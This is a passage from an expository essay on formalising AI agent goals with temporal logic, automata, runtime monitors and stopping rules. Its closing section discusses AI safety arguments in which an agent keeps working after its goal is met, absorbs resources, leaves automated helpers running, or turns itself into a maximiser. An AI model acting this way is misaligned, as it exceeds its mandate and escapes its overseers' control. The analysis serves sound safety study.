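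LDLf can express whatever a regular expression can, while LTLf corresponds to the weaker first-order logic. The extra power doesn't raise the worst-case complexity of reasoning, since deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for both. (PSPACE problems can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input.) However, Smith and Vardi found that the published construction for LDLf recurses forever if an iteration applies to something that can match zero steps, as in (look∗)∗. They fix this by replacing the expressions with small automata.

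### From the formula to an automaton

A *finite automaton* reads a trace one step at a time and stores only its current position, which is one of finitely many. These positions are usually called "states", but we call them *nodes* here to distinguish them from states of the inbox. One node is the start, a rule gives the next node for each node and action, and some nodes are *accepting*. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in an accepting node when the trace ends.

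To build one for the single-invoice task, ask after each step what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali split formulas into a part about the current step and a part about the next:

◇A ↔ A ∨ ○◇A

□A ↔ A ∧ •□A

The weak until splits in a similar way, into B ∨ (A ∧ •(A W B)). Start with (¬file W approve) ∧ ◇file and consider each possible first action:

1. If the agent gets approval, the first half is settled, and ◇file remains.
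2. If it files, the first half is false, because "approve" and "¬file" are both false at this step. Nothing that happens later can change that.
3. If it does anything else, the whole formula remains.

From ◇file, a filing leaves nothing to satisfy, and any other action leaves ◇file. No other formulas arise, so the automaton has four nodes.

| Node | What remains | After "approve" | After "file" | After another action | Accepting? |
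|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | (¬file W approve) ∧ ◇file | approved | broken | new | no |
| approved | ◇file | approved | filed | approved | no |
| filed | true | filed | filed | filed | yes |
| broken | false | broken | broken | broken | no |

A node is accepting if the remaining formula is satisfied with no steps left. ◇file was inside a ○, which requires another step, so the agent can't stop in "new" or "approved".

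A specification for two invoices can run two copies of the automaton side by side, one for each invoice, and accept only if both copies accept. This combination is called the *product* of the automata. It has 4 × 4 = 16 nodes, but the seven that include "broken" can merge into one, which leaves ten. The table shows two runs through it.

| Step | First run | Node | Second run | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
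| start | | new, new | | new, new |
| 1 | approve₁ | approved, new | approve₁ | approved, new |
| 2 | file₁ | filed, new | file₁ | filed, new |
| 3 | approve₂ | filed, approved | file₂ | broken |
| 4 | file₂ | filed, filed | approve₂ | broken |

Both runs contain the same four actions and leave the inbox empty, with two approvals on record. On this account, an agent completes a task by stopping in an accepting node, as it does in the first run. The second run goes wrong at step 3, and the late approval doesn't correct the error. If the first run had stopped after step 3, it would have broken no rule, but the task would be incomplete.

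The trace must record which invoice each action concerns. If it records only "approve, file", nobody can tell whether the agent filed the approved invoice or a different one. An automaton that tracks *n* invoices needs 3ⁿ + 1 nodes, which is 28 for three invoices and 59,050 for ten. In the worst case, the number of nodes is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) say in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* that such growth is rare in practice.

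Besides checking finished work, automata of this kind can determine when a learning agent earns a reward, as in *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (Lenaers and van Otterlo, 2021).

### Four verdicts while the work goes on

Someone watching an unfinished run wants to know more than whether it would count as complete if it stopped now. The answer also depends on which nodes the automaton can still reach:

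- *Satisfied for good*: the current node is accepting, and so is every node reachable from it.
- *Satisfied for now*: the current node is accepting, but some reachable node isn't.
- *Not yet satisfied*: the current node isn't accepting, but some reachable node is.
- *Violated for good*: neither the current node nor any reachable node is accepting.

These verdicts come from work on monitoring programs as they run. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues call the middle two temporary satisfaction and temporary violation. They proved that marking the automaton's nodes in this way gives the right verdict for every LTLf and LDLf formula. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) uses the same four verdicts for traces with integer variables, so *u* = 0 can be a numerical comparison instead of a proposition that is simply true or false.

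In the automaton for one invoice, "new" and "approved" are not yet satisfied, "filed" is permanently satisfied, and "broken" is permanently violated. The remaining verdict appears when we look at the parts of a specification separately. Suppose the inbox holds one invoice and a second may arrive.

| Trace so far | ◇file₁ | ¬file₁ W approve₁ | Inbox empty at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| look | not yet | for now | not yet |
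| look, approve₁ | not yet | for good | not yet |
| look, approve₁, file₁ | for good | for good | for now |
| look, approve₁, file₁, second invoice arrives | for good | for good | not yet |
| look, file₁ | for good | violated | for now |

In the last row, the agent files without approval. Only the middle column shows that the run can't be completed, while the other two show no problem.

The verdicts allow for every continuation one can write down, including those that can't happen. If the agent deletes the first invoice, ◇file₁ is still "not yet satisfied", because the automaton doesn't encode the fact that a deleted invoice can't be filed. To get the verdict "violated for good", one has to combine the automaton with a model of the inbox or add □¬delete₁ to the formula.

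A monitor can also guide the work. In DECLARE, an action is *legal* if the run could still end with every constraint satisfied after it. A constraint is *pending* if the trace so far doesn't satisfy it, and the run may end once no constraints are pending. At the start of the invoice task, file₁ is illegal because it leads to "broken". A program between a language-model agent and the filing system could use the same test to block the action.

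If nobody blocks an action that violates a rule, the specification can state what the agent must then do. LDLf can express the verdicts as formulas, so a rule can apply only once another rule is permanently violated. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues call such rules *compensation constraints*. For example, an agent that has filed an invoice without approval might have to notify the auditor. Doing so satisfies the compensation constraint, but the original rule remains violated.

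### Deciding when the trace ends

The condition "inbox empty at the last step" is never permanently satisfied while new invoices can arrive. Suppose a supplier sends a new invoice each time the agent files the previous one. The inbox is then empty after every filing but contains an invoice again one step later, and nothing in the trace shows which step is the last.

Gutierrez and colleagues illustrate the logical problem with an endless run in which a fact alternates between true and false. If an endless run satisfies a formula whenever some finite beginning of it does, this run satisfies both "the fact is true at the end" and its negation. Someone therefore has to decide where the trace ends, and there are several ways to do it.

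Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues (2024), in *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference*, count a task as complete the first time its formula becomes true. Their robot has to wash dishes and then dry them, after which a new episode starts with the next pile. An agent with this rule completes "empty the inbox" after every filing and then starts again. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, the agent succeeds if every possible course of its work reaches a moment when the formula is true, and it can stop there. Invoices that arrive after it stops don't affect its success. Under a third rule, an outside event, such as the office closing at five o'clock, ends the trace. This rule is the hardest for the agent, because an invoice that arrives at 4:59 may still be in the inbox at five through no fault of the agent's.

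A company that wants an empty inbox when the auditor arrives needs the third rule. If it only wants today's invoices filed, it can again list them at the start, because ◇file₁ stays satisfied whatever arrives later.

The end of the trace also limits "always", so □A requires A to hold only up to and including the last step. An agent told never to throw out older documents still obeys the rule if it throws them out a minute after its trace ends, unless a new trace with the same rule has begun. A requirement with no natural end needs a formula over infinite traces.

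### Rules that an idle agent satisfies

Someone who worries mainly about damage might give the agent only prohibitions, such as:

□¬delete ∧ (¬file W approve)

An agent that looks at the inbox once and stops satisfies this formula. So does an agent that does nothing, if we allow the empty trace, as De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues do. On the empty trace, every formula that starts with □ is true and every formula that starts with ◇ is false. The idle agent therefore gets the verdict "satisfied for now", which is correct for the prohibitions, but the three invoices are still in the inbox.

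Conditional duties have the same loophole. The formula □(approve → ◇file) requires a filing after every approval, so an agent that never asks for approval satisfies it without filing anything. Adding ◇approve closes the loophole, because the agent then has to get at least one approval and file after it.

One can check for this mechanically by testing whether the automaton's start node is accepting. If it is, doing nothing completes the task. The check is worth repeating on the node reached after one "look", because a specification can require activity without requiring progress. For example, "□¬delete ∧ ◇look" rejects the empty trace but accepts a single look.

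### Planning a run that satisfies the formula

A planner has to find actions whose trace satisfies the formula. Planning researchers call such formulas *temporally extended goals*, as opposed to goals that only describe an end state. According to *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022), if every action has exactly one outcome, planning for an LTLf goal is no harder in the worst case than planning for an end-state goal. Both problems are PSPACE-complete.

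If actions can have several outcomes, as when the filing system may reject a document, the agent needs a strategy that responds to what happens. The automaton must then be deterministic, with one next node for each step. A nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially smaller, but it may allow several next nodes for a step, and the right choice can depend on outcomes that haven't happened yet. For all three kinds of goal below, planning takes exponential time in the size of the domain (the description of the facts and actions), but how the time grows with the size of the goal depends on the kind of goal.

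| Goal | Each action has one outcome | Actions can have several outcomes: cost in the size of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| end state | PSPACE-complete | polynomial |
| LTLf formula | PSPACE-complete | doubly exponential time |
| formula about the past | PSPACE-complete | exponential time |

Formulas about the past look back from the last step instead of forward from the first. Their basic operators are Y A ("A was true one step ago") and A S B ("B was true at some point, and A has been true at every step since"). From these one can define O A ("A was true at least once") and H A ("A has always been true"). The single-invoice task becomes:

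H(file → O approve) ∧ O file

The advantage is that the truth of such a formula now depends only on the history so far, whereas the truth of an LTLf formula also depends on how the trace continues. O approve, for example, is true now if the agent is getting approval at this step or O approve was true one step ago. A planner can therefore keep O approve as an ordinary fact and update it after every action. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti do this for the key parts of the goal. With only polynomial overhead, this turns the problem into planning for an end state that includes the relevant facts about how the agent got there, which existing planners can solve without modification. For ten invoices, thirty extra facts are enough, three for each invoice, and the planner doesn't need the 59,050 nodes written out.

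Their paper also has a formula for a passenger who must pay a fare before each bus ride. For invoices it would read:

H(file → Y(¬file S approve))

Every filing needs an approval given since the previous filing. This version doesn't require invoice numbers, but it is stricter because it rejects an agent that collects both approvals before filing either invoice.

The two logics can express the same properties, but translating from one to the other can take triply exponential time with the best known methods. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) concludes that one has to state the requirement in terms of the past from the start to get the benefit. That is easy for "approved before filing" but harder for a rule like "file every approved invoice later".

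A goal can also arrive while the agent is working. Suppose the agent has gotten approval for the first of two invoices and filed it, and the manager then hands over a third with the same rule. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* treats the old goal as starting at the beginning of the run and the new one as starting now. If the agent instead planned for all three formulas from now, it would have to file the first invoice again. The automaton for the old goal stays in its current node, "filed, new", and the automaton for the new goal begins at its start node. The agent then looks for a strategy that satisfies both goals.

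In the worst case, this is no harder than planning for a single LTLf goal when outcomes are uncertain. In the experiments, rebuilding the old automaton from what remained of its formula was not competitive with keeping the automaton and moving its starting point. The method also detects conflicts between goals. If the manager instead says "ask me for no more approvals", the second invoice can never be filed properly, so no strategy satisfies both goals. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues leave open which goal the agent should then give up.

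## Goals that have no final state

"Keep the inbox empty" gives the agent no point at which it can stop, because a new invoice may arrive even after the inbox has been empty all week. "File as many invoices as possible" also has no end if invoices keep coming, because one more filing is always better. "Write a good review of the archive" has an end, but nobody has said what counts as good. Temporal logic can express the inbox rule exactly, but someone has to supply a number or a judge before the other two instructions can be specified that way.

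### Formulas for endless work

In LTL, where runs never stop, □ and ◇ cover all later steps, and there is no last one. Let *empty* be the fact that *u* = 0. The manager's instruction could mean at least three things:

- keep the inbox empty: □*empty*
- whenever it fills, empty it again: □(¬*empty* → ◇*empty*)
- empty it infinitely often: □◇*empty*

The last two are equivalent. ◇*empty* is true at any step where the inbox is empty, so requiring it only at the other steps changes nothing. On an endless trace, □◇*empty* rules out an agent that clears the inbox a thousand times and then never empties it again.

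Requiring an empty inbox doesn't ensure that the agent files each invoice, since deleting invoices also empties the inbox. The formula □(arrive*ᵢ* → ◇file*ᵢ*), with one copy for each invoice *i*, requires the agent to file every invoice that arrives. But the agent can satisfy all the copies without ever emptying the inbox, if it files the oldest invoice first and a new one always arrives just before it finishes.

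□*empty* is much stricter. It is false from the start if the inbox holds three invoices, and a single later arrival violates it. *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) describes agents whose goals are LTL formulas. If such an agent has the goal □*empty* but believes the inbox isn't empty, it first adopts the achievement goal of emptying it, then starts to maintain the condition. Its run can satisfy ◇□*empty*, "from some point on, always empty", but not the original formula. An agent can maintain a condition *proactively*, by foreseeing and avoiding violations, or *reactively*, by restoring the condition afterwards. An agent that can't stop suppliers from sending invoices can only be reactive, so □◇*empty* is the most it can aim for.

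Some maintenance goals do have an end. In an example from Dastani and colleagues, an assistant has to schedule a meeting and keep the participants available until it takes place:

◇(*scheduled* ∧ (*available* U *meeting*))

With a plain achievement goal, the assistant would be finished once the meeting was in everyone's calendar, and it would ignore a participant who cancelled the next day. The goal "Keep the inbox empty until the auditor leaves" also has an end, and can be written as *empty* U *left*, where U means "until".

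### Safety, liveness and finite records

Anyone who checks an endless run has only a finite record of it. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that this is no reason to switch to a logic of finite traces, because only the observation ends and the system keeps running. In their approach, a finite record confirms a formula if every endless continuation of the record satisfies it, and refutes the formula if none does. If only some do, there is no verdict yet.

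Which verdicts are possible depends on the kind of property. Leslie Lamport introduced the informal idea that a *safety* property forbids something bad and a *liveness* property requires something good to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definition of liveness and set it beside one of safety:

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
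- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

A *guarantee* property, also called a co-safety property, is the negation of a safety property. Every run that satisfies it has a finite beginning that ensures the property holds, however the run continues.

| Goal | Formula | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? | Kind |
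|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the inbox once | ◇*empty* | yes | no | guarantee and liveness |
| Keep it empty | □*empty* | no | yes | safety |
| Keep it empty until the auditor leaves | *empty* U *left* | yes | yes | guarantee |
| Empty it infinitely often | □◇*empty* | no | no | liveness |

*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes safety and co-safety as the two extreme cases: a finite observation can show that a safety property has been violated or that a co-safety property has been satisfied. According to *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021), a monitor for a safety property can therefore report only "violated" or "inconclusive". An agent whose goal is never to throw out an older document can't truthfully report that it has achieved the goal, only that it hasn't violated it so far.

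No finite record of a run can determine whether it satisfies □◇*empty*, which requires the inbox to be empty infinitely often. If the inbox stays empty after the record ends, the run satisfies the formula, and if it is never empty again, the run violates it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives "infinitely often" as an example of a property that is neither safety nor co-safety. Amjad and colleagues make the same argument about the rule that every request must eventually be acknowledged, and conclude that no monitor would be useful for it.

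Adding a time limit makes the goal a safety property. The formula □(*empty* ∨ ○*empty* ∨ ○○*empty*) forbids leaving invoices in the inbox for three steps in a row, so three such steps refute it. But clearing the inbox late once violates the goal permanently, even if the agent is always on time afterward.

Whether a verdict is still possible can also depend on when the record is examined. Suppose the agent must either hand the inbox to a colleague at its second step or empty it infinitely often. A handover at that step confirms the goal. Without one, only the "infinitely often" condition remains, and no later record can confirm or refute the goal. Amjad and colleagues call a record at this point an *ugly prefix*, which is the established term.

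Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For *empty* U *left*, the safety part is that the inbox doesn't fill before the auditor leaves, and the liveness part is that the auditor does leave. Total correctness splits into partial correctness, which is safety, and termination, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider fit programs that end into this scheme by repeating the final state forever. Safety proofs use an invariant, while liveness proofs use something like a variant.

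A proof can therefore confirm an endless goal, which no record can do. Suppose the agent files one invoice at every step if there is one, and at most one new invoice arrives in any two consecutive steps. Until the inbox is empty, *u* falls by at least 1 every two steps, so the inbox must eventually become empty. The same argument applies from any later step, which proves □◇*empty*. The proof depends on the assumption about arrivals, which is a safety property, so a record can at least show when it has failed.

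### More is always better

The goal "File as many invoices as possible" ranks runs instead of dividing them into those that satisfy it and those that don't. If the inbox holds three invoices and the filing system works, the best possible result is 3, and ◇(*f* = 3) expresses the goal. If one invoice is damaged, the best possible result is 2. An LTL formula can't compare *f* with its value in other runs, so someone has to work out the maximum first and put it into the formula.

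For a goal like "make the program faster", the maximum speed is usually unknown, so the agent might already have the fastest possible version and be unable to tell. Any reduction in running time, even a microsecond, would literally satisfy the instruction, but so small a gain is rarely what the person wants.

Sometimes there is no maximum. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" that improves forever, and asked when to drink it (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Suppose that drinking the wine on day *n* is worth 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) and never drinking it is worth 0.

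| Day of drinking | 1 | 2 | 9 | 99 | 999 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 |

Each day is worth less than the next, so an agent that compares today with tomorrow always waits. The values approach 1 as the days go on, but an agent that waits forever gets 0, which is less than it could have had on day 1.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne discuss a similar case in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). A man in Purgatory can spend a day in Hell to earn two days in Heaven. Each evening he gets the same offer, with the days in Heaven postponed, and he accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell. They argue that his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. The wine agent likewise compares drinking today with drinking tomorrow, even though tomorrow it will wait again.

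But foresight doesn't give the wine agent a stable plan either. Drinking on day *n* is the best choice only if the agent would never drink later, because drinking on any later day is worth more. Yet if it reached day *n* + 1 and expected never to drink after that, it should drink at once. So the agent would have reason to abandon a plan to drink on any particular day, and also a plan never to drink.

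An agent that can bind itself to a day in advance at least gets some wine. Arntzenius and colleagues think rational agents should welcome this ability, but it doesn't determine which day they should choose. They say the question "What should I do?" has no single answer when no option is best. If the value has an upper limit, as here, "pick a large number" is useful advice because the resulting value is close to the limit. If the value grows without limit, every choice is equally arbitrary, and one can only say that a later day is better than an earlier one.

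### Thresholds, deadlines and costs

The usual way to make such a goal completable is to settle for good enough. Peter Vallentyne points out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) that this still allows the agent to wait forever. If 0.9 is good enough, the agent may drink on day 9, but it may also wait, since more value is still available, and the same is true every day after that. His solution, which he thinks is probably the only one, is to judge whole strategies instead of single choices. Never drinking is then unacceptable because it yields nothing.

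A temporal formula is also true or false of a whole run. ◇(*drink* ∧ *day* ≥ 9) is false of the run in which the agent waits forever. However, the formula is a liveness property, so no finite record refutes it, and there is no particular day on which the agent fails. A threshold therefore works better with a deadline. If the agent must drink between day 9 and day 30, a full bottle on day 31 shows that it has failed.

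The table compares four stopping rules for the wine.

| Rule | Day | Value | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a value of 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | everything above 0.9 |
| Stop on day 30 | 30 | 0.968 | all later improvement |
| Stop when the next day adds less than 0.001 | 31 | 0.969 | many small gains |
| Charge 0.01 per day and maximise what is left | 9 | 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81 | value that isn't worth the wait at this price |

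A threshold guarantees the quality of a finished result, but the agent may never finish. In the example, it reaches 0.9 on day 9 but never reaches 1, and with a real program nobody may know beforehand which thresholds can be reached. A deadline or a budget ensures that the agent stops, as with the capped loop, but the result may fall short of the desired quality.

The third rule is unsafe because a small gain from the next step doesn't mean that little is left to gain. On day 31, the next day adds only 0.00095, but all the later days together could still add almost 0.031, about 33 times as much. In other cases, the total gain is unlimited even though the steps shrink.

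A penalty for time can create a best stopping point for a goal that otherwise has none. With a penalty of 0.01 per day, the best day to stop is day 9, because waiting from day 8 to day 9 adds 0.011 and waiting one more day adds only 0.009. Thomas Ferguson's lecture notes *Applications. Markov Models* cover searches in which the next result is uncertain. A best stopping rule exists for these searches if every further observation carries a penalty and the average of the squared values is finite.

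For example, suppose an agent tests new versions of a program, and each version's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent's result is its best score minus 0.02 for each test. If the best score so far is *s*, one more test raises it by (1 − *s*)²/2 on average. This equals the deduction when *s* = 0.8, so the agent should stop at the first version that scores at least 0.8. It needs five tests on average and ends with an average score of 0.9, or 0.8 after deductions. The stopping point depends on the size of the deduction, which the goal "make the program faster" doesn't specify.

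If the work never stops, even ranking the runs becomes difficult. An agent that files two invoices a day forever and one that files one a day forever both file infinitely many. Vallentyne describes a principle that compares running totals instead, where one run is at least as good as another if its total eventually stays at least as high. This correctly favours two invoices a day. But it also ranks the daily counts 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, although each sequence is a rearrangement of the other. A ranking has to give up either the principle that doing more on some days and no less on any is better, or the principle that the order of the days doesn't matter.

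### When nobody has defined "good"

We can write "Write a good review of the archive" as ◇*good*, treating *good* as an atomic fact, just like *empty*. Every theorem about ◇ still applies. But using the formula requires a list of the states in which *good* is true, which the logic does not provide.

One substitute is a rubric, a list of requirements that someone can check one by one. The review might have to name every supplier the company paid late, recommend at least one change, and be no longer than two pages. If an agent works until its review passes, the exit-test theorem guarantees only that the review meets the rubric. The agent could pass with an unhelpful review that recommends only "improving the process" and fail with an excellent one that needs a third page.

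The other substitute is a person's judgement, which turns the goal into ◇*approved*. A manager can notice faults that a rubric doesn't cover, but the agent can't tell by itself whether it has finished, and two managers may disagree. Approval also depends on the manager's reaction, so a review can satisfy the formula by flattering her rather than informing her.

Both substitutes assume that one can rank the possible reviews, at least roughly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses options that are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. In its example, Kay can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. A seventh day at the beach would improve the holiday, but she still couldn't rank it against the course, so the original options weren't equally good. A thorough ten-page review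 and a clear one-page review may also be incommensurable.

This causes trouble if the agent can change its mind. Suppose it writes eight pages of the long review and then switches to the short one. Each decision is defensible, since neither kind of review is better. Yet the result is worse than if it had written the short one from the start, because the eight pages were wasted.

Comparing each draft with the one before can also go wrong. The encyclopedia describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can earn $10,000 by moving up one setting, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up, and he ends in agony that no amount of money makes up for. An agent revising a review could similarly add a thousand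 qualifications, each making the text slightly more accurate and imperceptibly longer, until the review is unreadable. A judge who only checks whether each draft is better than the last will approve every change. Checking whether the draft is still acceptable gives the agent a point at which to stop.

### Standards that move

Suppose the manager reads the first draft and realises that she wanted a comparison of suppliers. *Good* could now mean good by her original standard or by the one she has when the agent delivers. The specification must state which, just as a program's postcondition must distinguish a variable's starting value from its final one. If it uses her original standard, the goal stays fixed, but the agent may deliver something she no longer wants. If it uses her standard at delivery, the agent may never finish, because each draft may lead her to ask for more.

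If the instruction is "find something interesting", success itself changes the standard. The first duplicate invoice the agent finds may interest the manager, but the tenth probably won't. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build this effect into a definition. They consider a system that produces a series of *artifacts*, which can be anything from images to theorems, and an observer who tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if the series has two properties:

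- *Novelty*: whatever the observer has learned by a given time, artifacts that are harder to predict always lie ahead.
- *Learnability*: the more of the series the observer has seen, the better it can predict any given later artifact.

Monthly reports that follow the same template are learnable but soon stop being novel. Strings of random letters, each longer than the last, become harder to predict, but studying the earlier strings doesn't help predict the later ones.

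Open-endedness in this sense is a property of what a system produces, so a system can have an endless goal without being open-ended. An agent that empties the inbox forever, for example, quickly becomes predictable. Open-endedness also depends on the observer's limits, because a system stops being open-ended for an observer that can't learn any more from the series, even if the system hasn't changed.

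The definition is objective once the observer is fixed. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring open-endedness for humans by how well people can predict the system. One could also ask people to rate novelty and learnability directly, or use a language model as the judge. However, novelty has the same form as □◇*empty*. It requires that something harder to predict always comes later, so no finite series can confirm or refute it. Learnability is closer to a safety property, since it fails as soon as seeing more of the series doesn't improve the observer's average prediction of some later artifact.

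Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree about which systems are open-ended, and whether a system could be its own observer. They also note that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage. A system could produce surprising and instructive chess problems forever without finding anything about late payments. A manager who wants to know about late payments still has to say so and decide when she has learned enough.

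## Why an agent may keep working after its goal is met

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a capable agent with the goal of filling a cauldron might never stop pouring, even though the goal seems to have an obvious end. His example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and the broom floods the workshop.

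Yudkowsky's example agent, whose goal is to fill a cauldron, assigns a probability to the cauldron being full. Evidence from its sensors never raises that probability all the way to 1, so the agent may keep working to raise it further. Cohen and Levesque's theory rules out this behavior by requiring an agent to drop its goal as soon as it believes the goal is met, but the theory treats belief as all-or-nothing rather than as a probability.

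### The cauldron argument

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The *expected utility* of a policy is the average of these numbers over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on a website for explaining mathematics and AI safety, gives an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The goal is bounded. Utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise.
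2. The broom follows the policy with the highest expected utility.
3. The broom is never certain that the cauldron is full.
4. More effort can always raise the probability a little.
5. So every policy has a better one that takes more effort, and the broom works as hard as it can.

When utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, expected utility equals the probability of success. Filling a second cauldron adds nothing, but raising the chance that the first is full from 0.999 to 0.9999 still increases expected utility.

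Premise 3 applies *Cromwell's rule*, the rule against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim about the world. The broom's camera might be faulty, or its memory corrupted. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) adds that the cauldron might leak, or that "full" might require water slightly above the brim. The last doubt is about what the goal means, so a better camera wouldn't remove it.

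Premise 4 is separate because doubt keeps the broom working only if the broom can do something about it. If the well has run dry, the broom has no reason to prefer one action to another, however unsure it is.

The flood also happens because the utility function leaves out almost everything Mickey cares about, including a dry floor, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2016 talk at Stanford, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. If the function assigned −10 to a flooded workshop, the broom would stop pouring in time, but it could still keep measuring the water level and sealing hairline cracks.

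Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes a similar argument about an AI that has to produce exactly one million paperclips. The AI never assigns zero probability to having failed, so it does better by recounting the paperclips than by stopping. Recounting helps only if the AI could make up a shortfall.

### A completable goal and an endless way of choosing

Yudkowsky uses the word *task* for a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within bounded space, time and effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" does not meet this definition. The cauldron goal appears to meet it, since it concerns one cauldron and one morning, and a few buckets should be enough to earn the highest possible score.

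The goal formula, "The cauldron is full at some point before 1 p.m.", is completable because it is a guarantee property, which a finite record of the facts can confirm. But the rule for choosing actions, "make this formula as probable as possible", has no end. Arbital therefore applies the definition to the goal and the rule together.

Suppose the invoice agent has filed all three invoices and estimates a 0.99 probability that they are safely in the archive. Each further check finds and repairs half of the faults that could remain, so it halves the probability that something is still wrong.

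| Further checks | Probability of success | Gain from the last check | Probability minus 0.001 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | 0.995375 |

An agent that maximises the probability in the second column never stops. If each check subtracts 0.001 from its score, the agent maximises the last column and stops after three checks, because a fourth would raise the probability by less than 0.001. An agent that accepts any probability of at least 0.95 stops at once.

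A real computer would eventually break premise 3 because it stores numbers with limited precision, but this is not a reliable safety feature. If the agent computes its probability of success as an ordinary 64-bit number, the result rounds to exactly 1 after 48 checks. Stopping and continuing then look equally good, so the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If the agent stores the probability of failure instead, that number takes over a thousand checks to round to 0.

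### The price of effort

Whether a penalty on effort prevents excessive work depends on the size of the penalty and on how quickly the benefit of further effort shrinks. Doubt falls quickly if each unit of effort halves it. Suppose instead that the doubt after *n* units is 0.01/(*n* + 1), so that later units remove a much smaller fraction of the remaining doubt.

| Cost per unit of effort | Units worth doing if each halves the doubt | Units worth doing if the doubt is 0.01/(*n* + 1) |
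|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | 99 |
| 0.000000000001 | 33 | 99,999 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

In the middle column, making the penalty for effort a thousand times smaller adds only ten checks, so a small penalty isn't enough to support the argument. The broom would flood the workshop, rather than just be slightly overcautious, only if effort carried almost no penalty and the returns shrank slowly.

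Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a powerful AI would have enormous resources and little to use them for besides checking that its goals are met. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI with many goals, most of them easy to satisfy. While other goals still need resources, extra checking takes resources away from them. Once those goals are satisfied, a single goal that the AI is never sure of having achieved can absorb whatever is left. This argument holds if the AI places no value on unused resources. A designer who wants the agent to stop has to penalize effort even when the agent has nothing else to do.

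The penalty for checking must also cover checks the agent automates. If the agent incurs a penalty of 0.001 for each check it makes itself but none for checks by a program it has written, it can accept a single penalty for writing the program and leave it running.

A deadline, which the cauldron goal already has, limits an agent's time but not its effort within that time. If each check takes a minute and the deadline is ten minutes away, one agent can make only ten checks, but a thousand copies of it could make ten thousand. A deadline also makes the agent indifferent to what happens afterwards. The broom's score depends only on the water level up to 1 p.m., so it has no reason to switch off helper brooms that are still pouring at 2 p.m.

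### Settling for 95 per cent

*Satisficing* means accepting any option that is good enough. The 0/1 utility function already satisfices in one sense, since it treats all full cauldrons as equally good, but an agent maximising expected utility still prefers whichever policy makes a full cauldron most likely. Arbital's entry instead applies the threshold to policies, so that any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 is acceptable and the broom may carry out whichever it finds. This goal seems to be a task, because policies that take ever more effort do not count as ever better.

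A satisficer's behavior depends on what its threshold applies to. If it must reach an *expected number* of at least nine paperclips, it can accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. It will then almost certainly end up with none. A threshold on the probability of having at least nine paperclips excludes this gamble.

A rule that accepts any plan whose probability of success clears a threshold permits moderation but doesn't require it. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that has to paint one car pink. If the threshold is 0.95, a plan that succeeds with probability 0.99999999 is also acceptable, even if it consumes a country's worth of paint. The agent's choice among acceptable plans depends on the order in which it searches, so a designer who hasn't thought about that order can't predict what the agent will do.

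One acceptable plan may be to build a maximiser, or to become one. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, starts from an inequality, where E is the expected value and *U* the utility:

E(*U*, given an agent that maximises *U*) ≥ E(*U*, given an agent that satisfices *U*)

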